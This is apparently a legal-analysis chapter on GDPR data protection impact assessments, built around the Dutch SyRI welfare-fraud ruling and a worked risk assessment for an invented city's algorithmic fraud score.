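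The other reason was that the State had not explained why it did not assess each project, given how extensively and seriously SyRI intruded on private life. The court added that it knew of only five projects. If a full DPIA takes 150 hours, five would have taken 750 hours over several years, so the State could hardly have argued that the work was unmanageable.

This second reason fits poorly with the text of Article 35(10). A controller that meets the conditions of the exception does not have to explain why it has done no further DPIA, however many projects it runs. The reason makes more sense under the European Convention on Human Rights, where a state has to justify an intrusion and the safeguards around it. It could also refer to the member state's power to require another assessment. The Dutch State could have used that power for SyRI, but its own minister would then have had to carry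 out the further assessment.

### Nobody had to assess a project as a whole

The court discussed the DPIA while considering whether anyone had checked that each project was necessary and proportionate. Under the SyRI legislation, each participating body tested only whether its own data were necessary. The tax authority could rightly conclude that its income figures were relevant, and the municipality that its housing records were, but no one had to assess whether combining all these files on every resident of a district was proportionate. The State argued that the separate tests amounted to a full review, but the court disagreed in paragraph 6.100.

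The steering group did not fill the gap either. Its advice was not binding and had no explicit basis in the law. Its members represented organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The Inspectorate had a seat in the group, could join an alliance itself and made the final selection of people for risk reports. The State did not explain how it kept these roles apart.

The State also cited earlier judgments that allowed authorities to link files to choose whom to inspect. The court replied that those cases involved limited data sets and objectively justified risk profiles. SyRI could use far more data from many more sources, and nobody outside the government could examine the basis for its indicators.

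The court concluded in paragraph 6.106 that the legislation contained too few safeguards to satisfy the principles of purpose limitation and data minimisation. It relied on the large amount of data that SyRI could process and on the lack of a comprehensive, independent assessment before the minister approved a project. The court did not mention the missing DPIAs in that conclusion, but they played an indirect role because a DPIA of each project might have provided the comprehensive assessment that the law did not require, and the State had no good explanation for their absence.

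Even so, project-level DPIAs would have addressed only part of the court's objection. The minister, as controller, could have examined all the linked files together, which no participating body had to do. But the minister's DPIA would not have been independent, because the minister could have approved a project against the data protection officer's advice.

DPIAs would also not have fixed the law's main defect, its lack of transparency. People could not find out how the model worked or defend themselves against a risk report, and the court could not verify that the Inspectorate had validated the indicators. The court saw a danger that SyRI would unintentionally make connections based on bias, for example against people with a low income or a migration background. An unpublished DPIA would have left most of these problems in place, though it could have forced the ministry to look for bias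 before it started work in a poor district.

### What the court did not decide

The court declared the provisions on SyRI non-binding because they violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It used principles from the GDPR to interpret that article. In paragraph 6.107 it declined to decide whether the legislation also violated specific provisions of the GDPR, so it never found a breach of Article 35.

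The claimants had not asked for such a finding. They invoked Articles 5, 6, 13, 14, 22 and 28 of the GDPR, but not Article 35. The State raised the DPIA in its defence, which helps explain why the court dealt with it so briefly. The judgment also comes from a court of first instance, and other courts do not have to follow it.

The court also did not hold that every project under the same law needs its own DPIA. It rejected the State's explanation, and a better one might have succeeded. Accepting a legislative assessment that meets every condition of Article 35(10) would not contradict the SyRI judgment.

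The State might also have argued that the projects were similar operations, which Article 35(1) allows a single assessment to cover. This argument had some merit, because the same foundation processed the data for every project, the same unit analysed the hits, and the Inspectorate had validated only one risk model, for use in neighbourhoods. But the participants, the data, the residents and the share of wrong hits could differ between projects. A common DPIA of the neighbourhood model with a supplement for each district would have been easier to defend than a single assessment of the legislation.

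Several other claims failed. The court did not order the State to publish its risk models or to destroy the data it had collected. It also accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate and sufficiently urgent aim. It left intact section 64 of the same act, which allows public bodies to exchange data to combat fraud without using SyRI and which became important after the judgment.

### How others read the ruling

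Human Rights Watch's *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor*, published the day after the judgment, treats the DPIA as a major point. It reports that the court found the government's "one-size-fits-all approach" may have overlooked the need for an assessment of each local project. "Found" is too strong, though "may" is fair. The court asked why the State had not assessed each project and received no satisfactory answer, but it did not find that the State had overlooked a need.

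Human Rights Watch also writes that every municipal project adapted SyRI to its own fraud-detection needs, which, if true, would be a strong reason for separate DPIAs. The alliances did choose an aim and a set of data for each project, but the explanatory notes to the decree described project-specific models as something for the future. The report of an order to stop using SyRI is also imprecise, because the court declared the legislation non-binding and issued no such order. In practice this made little difference, since the minister could not run SyRI without the legislation.

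Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, consider that the court "harshly criticised" the State over the missing DPIAs but "stopped short" of finding a violation of Article 8 on that basis. This matches the judgment, although "harshly" is debatable because the court accepted the State's reading of Article 35(10) and objected mainly to the lack of information.

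Appelman and colleagues have a more basic objection to the court's method. They doubt that the court had sufficient grounds for reading the GDPR's principles into Article 8 of the convention, because the convention and EU law are separate legal systems. The court could have applied the GDPR directly alongside the convention. They suggest it preferred the convention because this is common practice in the Netherlands and because it avoided a technical analysis and possible questions to the Court of Justice. If the court had applied Article 35 directly, it would have had to decide whether the SyRI legislation regulated the specific processing, and perhaps ask the Court of Justice what that condition means. Controllers elsewhere in the EU could then have used the answer for their own DPIAs.

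Dutch commentary also emphasised the general principles. In the heading of their case note *SyRI-wetgeving in strijd met artikel 8 EVRM*, Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak (2020) give transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation as the reasons the legislation breached Article 8 ECHR. Another case note, *Komt een fraude-opsporingssysteem bij de rechter*, looks in particular at how the court derived a transparency requirement from Article 8. This emphasis reflects the judgment better than a summary that puts the DPIA first.

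### Project assessments after SyRI

The State did not appeal. State Secretary Van Ark gave the reasons in a letter to the lower house of parliament on 23 April 2020 (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2020). She wrote that the court had confirmed that the government may use new technology against fraud, and that SyRI had not proved effective or efficient. No SyRI projects were running, and the ministry would not consider new requests. According to Privacy First, several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using the system in 2019.

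Van Ark did not mention DPIAs, but her admission about effectiveness bears on whether the processing was necessary, which every DPIA has to assess. Appelman and colleagues cite a 2019 press report that SyRI had not uncovered a single case of fraud. With a DPIA for each project, the ministry would have had to consider the results of earlier projects before approving later ones.

She also announced that cooperation through the LSI would continue. The participating bodies still run joint projects in neighbourhoods under section 64, but without SyRI's risk model. Each body uploads the addresses where it suspects a violation. The project leader compares the lists, and an address normally goes to a joint case meeting if at least two bodies have an interest in it.

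These projects do have DPIAs. A template from Rijksoverheid (2022), the central government's website, has a blank for the municipality's name and treats a DPIA as mandatory for the joint processing. After telling the court that SyRI projects needed no separate DPIA, the government provided a standard form for assessing quite similar projects. The judgment may have encouraged this, but Article 35 would probably require a DPIA anyway for linking several authorities' files on people who depend on benefits.

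The research firm Pro Facto examined the practice for the ministry, including four projects in detail. Its report, *Privacy en non-discriminatie bij samenwerking in de Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (2024), describes a two-level system. The LSI has overarching DPIAs, which it was revising at the time, for the different types of project. Each project plan contains a DPIA of the joint processing, based on a standard format. The participants also write their own DPIAs, or make other written arrangements, for the work they do separately. This is close to a common DPIA with a supplement for each project.

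The researchers were mostly positive about data protection but found some of the local checks limited. At the Social Insurance Bank, which pays state pensions and child benefit, the data protection officer reviewed only the standard format, not the completed version for each project, although a privacy expert from every participating body had to approve the plan. In the projects studied, the municipalities' officers reviewed the completed DPIA, and one review led to additional privacy instructions for the project leader.

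A problem the court had identified in SyRI also persisted. Each body selected addresses by its own criteria, and the others could not see how it chose them. One data protection officer asked the participants to share the DPIAs for their separate work, but they did not. Pro Facto recommended that they tell each other more about how they select addresses, because a body that receives an address must be able to judge whether it may lawfully use that address.

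Discrimination received even less attention. The project plans hardly discussed it and contained no concrete measures to prevent it. Nobody systematically checked whether the selection criteria led to an unjustified overrepresentation of certain groups. Pro Facto recommended a separate non-discrimination assessment for each project. Carrying out a DPIA for every project therefore does not guarantee that anyone examines the risk that worried the court most about problem districts, especially if the standard format barely covers it.

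A closer check led the UWV to suspend its participation in area-based projects in September 2023, on the advice of its data protection officer. The officer objected that residents of a selected area were more likely to face an inspection than people who lived a few streets away.

### The act on data-sharing partnerships

Soon after the judgment, the government proposed a broader law on joint data processing, the *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (WGS), which critics called "Super SyRI". The coalition behind the lawsuit wrote to the cabinet in May 2020 that the government had accepted the ruling by not appealing. In Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), the coalition summarised the judgment as finding that SyRI lacked clear limits and effective safeguards against abuse and arbitrariness.

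The WGS, published in Staatsblad (2024), the Dutch official gazette, is only partly a successor to SyRI. The government's explanatory notes, the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting*, name four partnerships. Two deal with financial crime and unexplained wealth, and the other two are the regional information and expertise centres and the "care and safety houses". The LSI is not among them, but the bill allowed the government to add partnerships by decree, including in social welfare. Parliament secured a role in such additions through an amending act of 26 June 2024, Staatsblad's *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024).

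A partnership that wants to rely on an assessment of the WGS faces the question of whether the law regulates the specific processing, which the court left open in the SyRI case. Appelman and colleagues, writing about the bill as it stood in 2021, objected that a framework law leaves most details to decrees and so prevents a thorough public debate about each system. Leaving details to decrees also weakens any reliance on Article 35(10), unless the decrees settle those details and a DPIA covered them too.

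The court had criticised the lack of independent review in SyRI, and the issue came up again when the government drafted the decree under the WGS. The partnerships were to have advisory committees with members from the participating organisations. Advice on the draft, published in the Government Gazette (Staatscourant, 2024), urged the government to add an independent outside view, for example by appointing an external chair.

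## Reusing an assessment made before the GDPR applied

An assessment written before 25 May 2018 can still serve as a DPIA if it contains everything Article 35 requires and still describes the system in use. By the end of 2026, such an assessment of an AI system will rarely meet both conditions, because the owner has probably retrained the system, connected new data or found new uses for the results. An assessment that fails either condition is useful mainly as source material for a new DPIA.

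Suppose a second city has scored its welfare recipients since 2015. It wrote a 12-page privacy impact assessment in 2014, before the supplier had trained the model, and nobody has opened the document since. The city has to find out whether Article 35 applies to a system that was already running when the GDPR began to apply, whether an official check under the old law exempts it, and what the 2014 assessment is missing.

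### Systems already running in 2018

Recital 171 of the GDPR (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) gave controllers the two years before the regulation applied to bring existing processing into line with it. The Data Protection Directive (European Union, 1995) had similarly allowed three years from when the national rules took effect, and longer for paper files.

But the recital does not mention DPIAs, and Article 35(1) requires a DPIA "prior to the processing", which is no longer possible for a system that started in 2015. In their April 2017 draft guidelines, the regulators in the Article 29 Working Party applied the duty only to processing that began after 25 May 2018 and "strongly" recommended a DPIA for older systems. In the final guidelines that October, they extended the duty to existing processing that is likely to be high-risk and whose risks have changed.

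It is less clear whether an old system needs a DPIA if its risks are high but unchanged. The Working Party says that even if no DPIA was due on 25 May 2018, the controller will need to do one "at the appropriate time" as part of its general accountability. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) lists existing processing as a reason for a DPIA only where the risks have changed. IHK, a German chamber of commerce, takes a stricter view in a newsletter, telling members that existing processing is not exempt and needs a DPIA if the usual conditions are met or new risks call for one.

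The stricter reading is more convincing. Article 35 has no exception for old systems, and each new round of scoring is processing that has not happened yet. Under the looser reading, a city could avoid a DPIA for decades just because it bought its software early. A controller could reasonably have argued in May 2018 that the appropriate time had not yet come, but that argument is very weak more than eight years later.

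### Prior checks under the 1995 directive

Article 20 of the 1995 directive required each member state to decide which kinds of processing were likely to present specific risks and to ensure that such processing was examined before it started. Either the data protection authority did this "prior checking" after the controller notified it, or a data protection official did it and consulted the authority in cases of doubt.

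Some of these checks covered systems that would now need a DPIA. According to Smolle, state law in Rhineland-Palatinate required a prior check, with some exceptions, for processing that involved sensitive data or was meant to evaluate someone's personality, including their creditworthiness, performance or behaviour. A welfare-fraud score could well have fallen under that rule.

The Article 29 Working Party exempts a system from the DPIA if it passed a prior check and its controller has operated it the same way since. It bases this exemption on the last sentence of Recital 171, which keeps authorities' authorisations under the old directive in force until they are amended, replaced or repealed.

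The exemption has a weak legal basis because neither a recital nor guidelines can create an exception to Article 35. The recital covers only authorisations by supervisory authorities, while the Working Party also accepts a check by a data protection official. A controller would take a risk by relying on the exemption if its only evidence were an old opinion from its own official.

The second city's 12 pages are not a prior check, because the city wrote them itself. To use the exemption, it would have to find a decision or opinion from the time that shows who examined the system and what they examined, then compare that description with the current system. The Working Party lists the conditions that must have stayed the same, including the purpose, the data, the recipients, the retention period and the security measures. If any of them has changed and the processing is likely to be high-risk,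 the city should do a DPIA, even if it believes the risk is the same. If a planned change is significant, the city should do the DPIA before making it.

Article 20(3) of the directive also let member states carry out a prior check while they prepared a law, if the law defined the nature of the processing and laid down appropriate safeguards. A government would struggle to defend such a check as a legislative assessment now, because Article 35(10) requires a DPIA and a prior check could involve much less. The government could rely on Recital 171 only if the supervisory authority had authorised the processing.

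### How national authorities treated older systems

Austria put its transitional rule into binding law through a regulation by its data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2018), which took effect on the day the GDPR began to apply. The regulation exempts systems from the assessment requirement if they had been subject to prior checking and were in the national register by the end of 24 May 2018. It also exempts certain systems that the old law had exempted from notification. Both exemptions apply only if the system complied with the GDPR at the end of 24 May 2018 and its controller has made no substantial changes since.

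The second group goes beyond the Working Party's exemption because it can include systems that no authority ever examined. Austria could exempt this group because Article 35(5) allows an authority to list processing that needs no DPIA. The exemption saves less work than it seems to, because a controller that relies on it may have to show that its system had a legal basis in May 2018, collected no more data than necessary and gave people the required information. Much of that analysis would also appear in a DPIA.

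The French authority, the CNIL, gave controllers three years to carry out a DPIA for systems that had properly completed the formalities under the old French law. That period ended in May 2021, so French controllers can no longer rely on it.

The ICO gives more weight to the content of the earlier work than to its official status. Its guidance says an organisation needs no DPIA for existing processing if it has already considered the relevant risks and safeguards in another way, unless the nature, scope, context or purposes have changed significantly. This is the most favourable rule for a controller with a thorough privacy impact assessment from 2014. It would be of little help to the second city, whose assessment predates the model. EU institutions have their own transitional rules, which the EDPS (2021) explains in its guidance on moving from Regulation 45/2001.

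None of these authorities treats an assessment as worthless because of its date, and neither did the court in the SyRI case.

### Checking an old assessment for gaps

Older assessments vary greatly in quality. Some organisations followed published methods, such as the British code of practice (2014), the Spanish guide (2014), the French method (2015) or the EU template for smart meters. The Article 29 Working Party names all four as examples of existing frameworks, and lets controllers choose any method that meets its criteria for an acceptable DPIA. An organisation that carefully used one of these four may have little to add to its assessment.

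A file from a prior check can contain much less, because the check started from a notification. Under Article 19 of the directive, a notification had to state at least the controller's identity, the purposes, the categories of people and data, the recipients and any planned transfers outside the EU. It also had to describe the security measures in general terms. It did not have to compare the plan with less intrusive alternatives or estimate how likely people were to suffer harm.

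The table compares the four elements of Article 35(7) with a file consisting of such a notification and a security review. The middle column is an assumption based on Article 19, so a controller should replace it with the contents of its own file.

| Required element | What the old file probably contains | What the controller must add |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the operations and purposes | Purposes, categories of data and people, recipients | Every stage from the data source to the final decision, with the current model, threshold and retention periods |
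| Necessity and proportionality | A legal basis and a general statement of the public interest | Evidence that the system works, a reason for each kind of data and a comparison with milder methods |
| Risks to people | Hacking, leaks and loss of data | Harm that occurs when the system works as planned, such as wrong flags, with its likelihood and severity |
| Measures against those risks | Passwords, backups and access rules | Protection against wrong or unfair decisions, ways for people to exercise their rights, and proof that each measure is in operation |

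The row on risks often needs the most work, because information security staff usually assess risks to the organisation, while Article 35 requires an assessment of risks to people. For example, a city could protect its benefits system with strong passwords and still wrongly stop payments to hundreds of residents.

Controllers also need to check whether the safeguards described in the old assessment are in place. The EDPB asks them to record each measure as planned, partially implemented or implemented, and to use "implemented" only if there is evidence that the measure works in practice. If the 2014 assessment relied on a caseworker reading every flagged file, but the city cut those posts in 2019, the new DPIA cannot count that safeguard.

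The old file may also lack the views of the people affected and current advice from the data protection officer. An officer who approved the project in 2014 applied a different law, and probably reviewed a different system, so the city should ask for new advice.

One advantage of assessing an old system is that its owner can see how it has performed. Suppose the 2014 assessment expected half of all flags to be correct, but investigators have since found fraud in only 420 of 3,000 flagged cases, or 14%. The city should use the actual 14% figure when it assesses necessity, and should find out why the estimate was wrong. It should also put the current date on the new DPIA and attach the old assessment as an annex. A DPIA finished in 2026 can support a decision about future scoring, but it cannot show that the city assessed the risks in time for earlier rounds.

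### Changes that require a review

Under Article 35(11), a controller must check its practice against its DPIA at least when the risk changes. The paragraph sets no fixed interval for these checks and does not expressly require the controller to rewrite the DPIA. However, if the review shows that the system does something new that is likely to be high-risk, Article 35(1) requires an assessment of the new operation before it starts. Article 24 also requires controllers to review and update their data protection measures where necessary.

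The second city has no DPIA to compare its practice with, so a review under paragraph 11 would achieve little. A change in the risk from such a system is a reason to carry out a first DPIA.

The next table shows how the legal test applies to six common changes in AI systems. The right-hand column gives the closest example from the 2017 guidelines unless it cites another source.

| Change | When the risk changes and a review is mandatory | Closest guidance |
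|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Errors become more common, or shift from one group to another | No example of retraining, but a change in "supporting assets" can matter |
| New data source | It reveals more about people or brings in unreliable records | Changes in the data collected or in data combinations |
| New population | The model makes more mistakes about the new group, or mistakes hurt its members more | New groups become vulnerable to discrimination; the ICO also mentions shifting demographics |
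| Moved threshold | More honest people face an investigation | No example of a threshold |
| Replacement of the model | The new model makes different errors or is harder to explain | A new technology comes into use |
| New use of the output | A score that led to a letter now leads to a suspended payment | Data serve a different purpose, or automated decisions have more significant effects |

The EDPB's explainer for the template helps in applying the guidelines to retraining, because it lists models among the assets that a DPIA should describe. A retrained model is therefore a changed asset, although not every retraining changes the risk.

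A city has to compare a model's errors by group before it can conclude that retraining has left the risk unchanged, because the overall error rate can stay the same while one group's rises. Suppose there are 10,000 honest recipients, of whom 2,000 are self-employed. The old model wrongly flags 4% of both the self-employed and the rest, or 400 people in total. The retrained model wrongly flags 12% of the self-employed (240 people) and 2% of the rest (160 people). The total is still 400, but an honest self-employed person is now three times as likely to face an investigation.

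The risk can also change even if the software stays the same. The Article 29 Working Party includes changes in the organisational or societal context among those that can affect risk, and the EDPB's template has a separate box for them. For example, if a city closes its hardship fund for people whose benefits it stopped by mistake, a wrong flag does more damage. The ICO's guidance on AI gives the example of people who change their behaviour in response to a system, so a model trained on their earlier behaviour may fit them less well.

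Some changes lower the risk, such as when caseworkers start making decisions that the software used to make, or when monitoring is no longer systematic. The Working Party accepts that a review may then show that the processing no longer needs a DPIA. The controller should record that conclusion.

Reviewing a DPIA on a fixed schedule when nothing appears to have changed is good practice, not a legal duty. The April 2017 draft of the guidelines recommended a new assessment after three years, or sooner for fast-changing systems. The final version dropped the three-year period and recommends continuous review and regular reassessment. Three years would be far too long for a model that its supplier retrains every month. For such a model, the city could decide in advance how large a change in certain measurements leads to a review, such as the number of flags, the share that prove correct and the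 error rate for each group. The law does not require this method, but a city that measures nothing is unlikely to notice when the risk has changed and a review has become mandatory.

A log of changes makes later reviews easier. The EDPB's template has one field for the history of changes to the processing and another for changes to the DPIA. If the first lists four new versions of a fraud model since 2022 and the second lists no updates in that time, the data protection officer can see which changes nobody has assessed. A dated note with the test results and why the risk is unchanged may be enough for a minor update. If the city wants to use the scores for something new, it should finish the assessment before any caseworker acts on them.

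## Carrying out the risk analysis

Article 35(7) requires an assessment to describe the processing, its necessity and proportionality, the risks to people, and the measures against those risks. The GDPR does not prescribe an order of work or a way to measure risk.

The main common format is the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026). The EDPB adopted it on 10 March 2026, published it with an explainer on 14 April and took comments until 9 June. According to the EDPB's consultation page, national authorities will adopt the final version either as their only template or as a "meta-template" that their own forms must be compatible with. No final version had appeared by early December, and the EDPB did not adopt one at its November plenary. The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), the press release for the March version, leaves the method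 of risk analysis to controllers.

Suppose the city that plans to score its welfare recipients uses the template. It has 10,000 recipients, about 200 of whom commit fraud.

### Describing the system

The city starts by listing the personal data, the purposes and any planned reuse. It then describes each stage of the processing, from collection to deletion. For the fraud score, the stages are importing the benefit, tax, housing and employment files, linking them by citizen number, calculating the scores, making home visits and deleting the linked file.

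The EDPB also wants an inventory of the assets the processing depends on, such as servers, software, models, staff and contracts. The controller needs to list only those whose compromise could plausibly affect people in a non-trivial way. The city should therefore include the scoring model, the investigators and the connection to the tax office, but it can leave individual laptops to its technical records.

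A description of an AI system can easily become too technical for the people who have to approve it. The ICO's guidance on AI suggests keeping two versions, one for specialists and one for everyone else. The city's statistician could check the first and its councillors could read the second, as long as someone checks that both describe the same system.

Planned reuse of data is easy to overlook. If the supplier trains the next version of the model on the results of home visits, that is a further use of the data. It could also make the new model less accurate, because the results cover only people the previous model selected and contain no information about fraud among people nobody visited.

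### Legal basis and data minimisation

The controller identifies a legal basis for each purpose, including reuse. For example, a city whose scoring system uses data on disability benefits would probably rely on its public task under Article 6(1)(e) for the scoring. Because these data reveal something about health, the city also needs an exception to the ban on processing special categories of data, such as the one in Article 9(2)(b) for social protection law. It has to analyse the reuse of data for retraining separately.

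Next, the city justifies each item of data, names its recipients and sets a retention period. It can test part of the justification by comparing a predictive model's results with and without a given file. Suppose the model catches 140 of the 200 fraud cases with all four files and 139 without the employment file. The city could hardly justify linking the employment records of 10,000 people to catch one more case. Even a large improvement would not be enough on its own, because a useful variable can still be too intrusive.

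The template also has a field for data quality. The city could require tax figures to be no more than 60 days old, and the links between files to be correct for at least 99.5% of recipients. The system could still attach someone else's records to 50 people at that standard. In its response to the consultation, the Confederation of European Data Protection Organisations, an umbrella body for associations of privacy professionals, asked for a clearer explanation of this field and practical examples (CEDPO (2026)).

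### Risks that exist when everything works

The EDPB separates design risks from risks that arise through faults, misuse or attack. Design risks exist "even if everything works exactly as designed and all actors follow the rules", according to the EDPB's explainer. They come from the purpose of the processing, the data and the designers' choices. The other risks include software bugs, wrong access rights, files sent to the wrong recipient, staff who exceed their authority, and ransomware.

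Suppose a test shows that the city's model wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 honest recipients, or 490 people. The supplier promised this error rate, the software has no bugs, and nobody has hacked the model. Encryption, backups and access logs would not save any of these people from an investigation. The city could protect them only by changing the design, for example by raising the threshold for flagging someone, making the consequences of a flag milder, or selecting people in another way.

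The same harm can often arise in both ways, and the remedy depends on which one it is.

| Harm | When the system works as designed | Through a fault, misuse or attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful investigation | The chosen threshold flags 5% of honest people | An employee loads last year's tax file |
| Indirect discrimination | An indicator, such as frequent moves, is more common among immigrants | An investigator visits only flagged people with foreign names |
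| Data linkage beyond purpose | The plan lets the housing department search the linked file | An employee copies the file for another project |
| Exposure of private data | Dozens of staff have permission to open every file | A former employee's account still works |

Design risks matter most for scoring and profiling because the harm comes from the intended result. The purpose of a fraud score is to treat people differently based on a prediction. Some of those predictions will be wrong each time the system is run, whereas a data breach may never happen.

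Earlier methods covered design risks less fully in the risk assessment itself. In its criteria for an acceptable DPIA, the Article 29 Working Party lists three events to assess: illegitimate access to data, undesired modification and disappearance. The CNIL's general method uses the same three. Both also cover matters such as data minimisation and people's rights, but mainly as requirements to meet. A controller that assessed only the three events could rate a fraud model as low-risk because its data were secure, even if the model wrongly flagged many honest people. The EDPB's template keeps the three events as a minimum for its section on faults and attacks, and has a separate table for design risks.

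The boundary is less clear for some AI systems. If a language model summarises a welfare file and invents a debt, that is a design risk, because such models generate plausible text whether or not it is true, and no component has necessarily failed. A fraud model that becomes less accurate as the labour market changes is harder to classify, since the cause could be the original design or poor maintenance. *One template to rule them all*, by the law firm Reed Smith, describes the separation as clear, but CEDPO warns that business teams may find it redundant or too complex. The city can avoid most of this trouble by recording each scenario once and referring to it elsewhere. The controller rates both groups of risks in a single table in the template.

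The analysis of faults should also cover ordinary human behaviour. *The Many Shades of Impact Assessments* (Dewitte, 2024) describes a Polish decision about a waste company that had printed a list of addresses where people were in quarantine with COVID-19. The regulator reprimanded the company because its risk assessment had left out the human factor. A city whose investigators carry printed lists of suspected fraudsters should likewise include the risk that someone leaves a list on a bus.

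### Necessity and proportionality

To assess necessity, the EDPB asks whether the processing is effective and whether it is the least intrusive option, and expects evidence about the alternatives. A project that fails this test cannot be justified by its proportionality, which is assessed by comparing its benefits with its effects on people's rights.

The EDPB's Opinion 11/2024, on facial recognition at airports, shows how a system's design can matter more than its general purpose. Airports wanted to speed up passenger checks, however the face data was stored. The EDPB considered that storing the data on passengers' own devices, which left them in control of it, could be compatible with the GDPR provisions it examined, but that central storage controlled by the airport or airline could not.

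A fair comparison has to include the version of the system that the city would really use. Suppose the city adds a caseworker who checks every flagged file before anyone visits. In the test, caseworkers cleared 402 of the 490 honest people, but also wrongly cleared 20 of the 140 who had committed fraud.

| Method | Files used | Fraud cases found, out of 200 | Honest people investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
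| Random visits to 208 people | Benefits | About 4 | About 204 |
| Comparison of declared income with tax records | Benefits and tax | 90 | 40 |
| Fraud score with caseworker review | Benefits, tax, housing and employment | 120 | 88 |

Random visits use the least data but find almost no fraud. The income comparison is less intrusive than the score but also less effective, so the score may still be necessary. But if the city defines its purpose as finding as much fraud as possible, it could call almost any extra data necessary.

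In the proportionality test, the city therefore has to weigh the difference between the last two rows. The score finds 30 more cases than the income comparison. If the average case involves €3,000, that is worth €90,000 a year before the cost of the software. To find them, the city links the housing and employment records of 10,000 people and investigates 48 more people who have done nothing wrong. On these figures, the income comparison looks like the better choice. The city could reasonably disagree if the score uncovered large organised frauds that the comparison missed, but it would need evidence of them.

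The test also needs care because it uses real people's files. The city can assess the test as a separate stage, in which no score reaches an investigator, and complete the DPIA before live use. This fits the Working Party's advice to repeat steps of the assessment as the design develops.

### Rating likelihood and severity

The EDPB defines a risk as a scenario that describes an event and its consequences for people. Controllers usually calculate the level of risk by multiplying likelihood by severity. They choose their own scale, typically with two to five levels, and must explain what each level means and which risks they accept.

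The city could use the following four-point scales. The severity wording resembles the CNIL's, which ranges from small inconveniences to consequences that people may never overcome.

| Level | Likelihood: chance per year for a person in the affected group | Severity for that person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1 in 1,000 | An inconvenience that soon passes |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 | Trouble that takes some effort to overcome |
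| 3 | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 | Serious harm that is hard to overcome |
| 4 | 1 in 10 or more | Harm that the person may never overcome |

Multiplying the two gives a result from 1 to 16. The city treats results up to 3 as low, 4 to 8 as medium and 9 or more as high. It measures likelihood for one person because the chance of wrongly flagging at least one person in the city is practically 100%. A scale based on that citywide chance would give 88 wrong investigations the same rating as 490.

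Modulating factors can raise or lower the result. The EDPB's examples of aggravating factors include a very large number of people, sensitive data, and people in a dependent position, such as children, patients or migrants. Design choices and safeguards can lower the risk. The city should not count a factor twice. If it has already rated a stopped payment as severe because recipients have no other income, it shouldn't add a point for their dependence on the benefit.

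Multiplication can also understate the most severe risks. The linked file might contain the address of a woman who is hiding from a violent former partner. If a leak is very unlikely, the formula gives 1 × 4 = 4, a medium risk. The EDPB notes in a footnote that a risk may be unacceptable if the harm could be extremely serious, however rarely the controller expects it to occur. The city therefore treats every risk with a severity of 4 as high.

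The term "inherent risk" in the EDPB's template can also cause confusion. In many risk methods it means the risk without any safeguards, but in the template it means the risk with the measures the controller planned from the start. Residual risk is what remains after the controller adds further measures. A controller could therefore make its DPIA look more effective, without making anyone safer, by leaving encryption out of the original plan and adding it later.

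### Guidance on accuracy, bias, explanation and human review

The EDPB's template has rows for fairness and accuracy, but no specific questions about AI. A controller could fill in both rows without comparing a model's errors between groups. CEDPO proposed a short set of prompts on AI, including bias and human oversight. Until the EDPB adds such prompts, controllers need to take these questions from other guidance.

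The EDPS (2025) guidance on AI risks for EU institutions follows the international risk-management standard ISO 31000. It covers technical measures for fairness, accuracy, data minimisation, security and people's rights, but leaves each institution to rate the likelihood and severity of its own risks. According to the National Law Review, its topics include bias in training data and data drift, which occurs when the data a model receives in use come to differ from the data it learned from.

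The ICO distinguishes between the accuracy of personal data and the statistical accuracy of a model. A fraud score recorded as an estimate is not necessarily incorrect data just because the person turns out to be honest. The city still has to know how often the model is wrong, and it should count wrongly flagged people and missed fraud separately, because a single accuracy figure is a poor guide. A model that never flagged anyone would catch no fraud but still be 98% accurate in this city, because 9,800 of the 10,000 recipients are honest.

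The CNIL's 2024 guidance on AI development includes discrimination caused by a biased system among the risks to consider in a DPIA. The ICO warns that removing a characteristic such as ethnicity from the data does not solve the problem, because other variables can act as substitutes for it. A postcode or the number of recent moves, for example, may reveal much the same information. To check for such bias, the city has to compare results between groups, which may require data it would otherwise not use.

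The EDPS wants institutions to be able to explain their systems. Its guidance recommends methods such as LIME and SHAP for models that nobody can interpret directly, according to BABL AI's *EU Watchdog Issues Comprehensive Guidance to Curb AI Risks Across Institutions*. These methods estimate how much each input contributed to a particular result, so they could show a caseworker that a score was high mainly because of three recent moves. The recipient would need a plainer explanation that includes where the data came from and how to correct errors in it. The ICO's guidance on explaining AI decisions, written with the Alan Turing Institute, covers who is responsible for a decision as well as the model's reasoning.

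The ICO also says that human reviewers need the competence and authority to overrule the system, and should not simply follow its recommendation. The ICO suggests testing them with deliberately misleading cases in which they ought to disagree with the system. If the city's caseworkers have three minutes per file and approve 99% of flags, the DPIA should not count their review as a strong safeguard.

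The CNIL's method is more useful for rating risks because it defines its levels, while the ICO's guidance is better for finding weaknesses in an AI system. The city can combine them.

### A risk register for the welfare-fraud score

Under the city's original plan, investigators visit everyone the model flags, and the city stops each person's payments until the investigation ends. The register below uses invented figures. The "before" figures take into account the safeguards in that plan, and the "after" figures also take into account the additional ones.

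| Risk | Before: likelihood × severity | Additional safeguards | After: likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful investigation | 3 × 4 = 12, high | A caseworker checks each file; payments continue until a decision | 2 × 2 = 4, medium |
| Indirect discrimination | 4 × 4 = 16, high | The same, and caseworkers may not treat frequent moves as evidence of fraud | 3 × 3 = 9, high |
| Data linkage beyond purpose | 4 × 3 = 12, high | Only six investigators have access; the city deletes the linked file after each round | 2 × 3 = 6, medium |
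| Unauthorised access | 2 × 4 = 8, high because of its severity | Protected addresses stay out of the file; the file exists for two days a month | 1 × 3 = 3, low |

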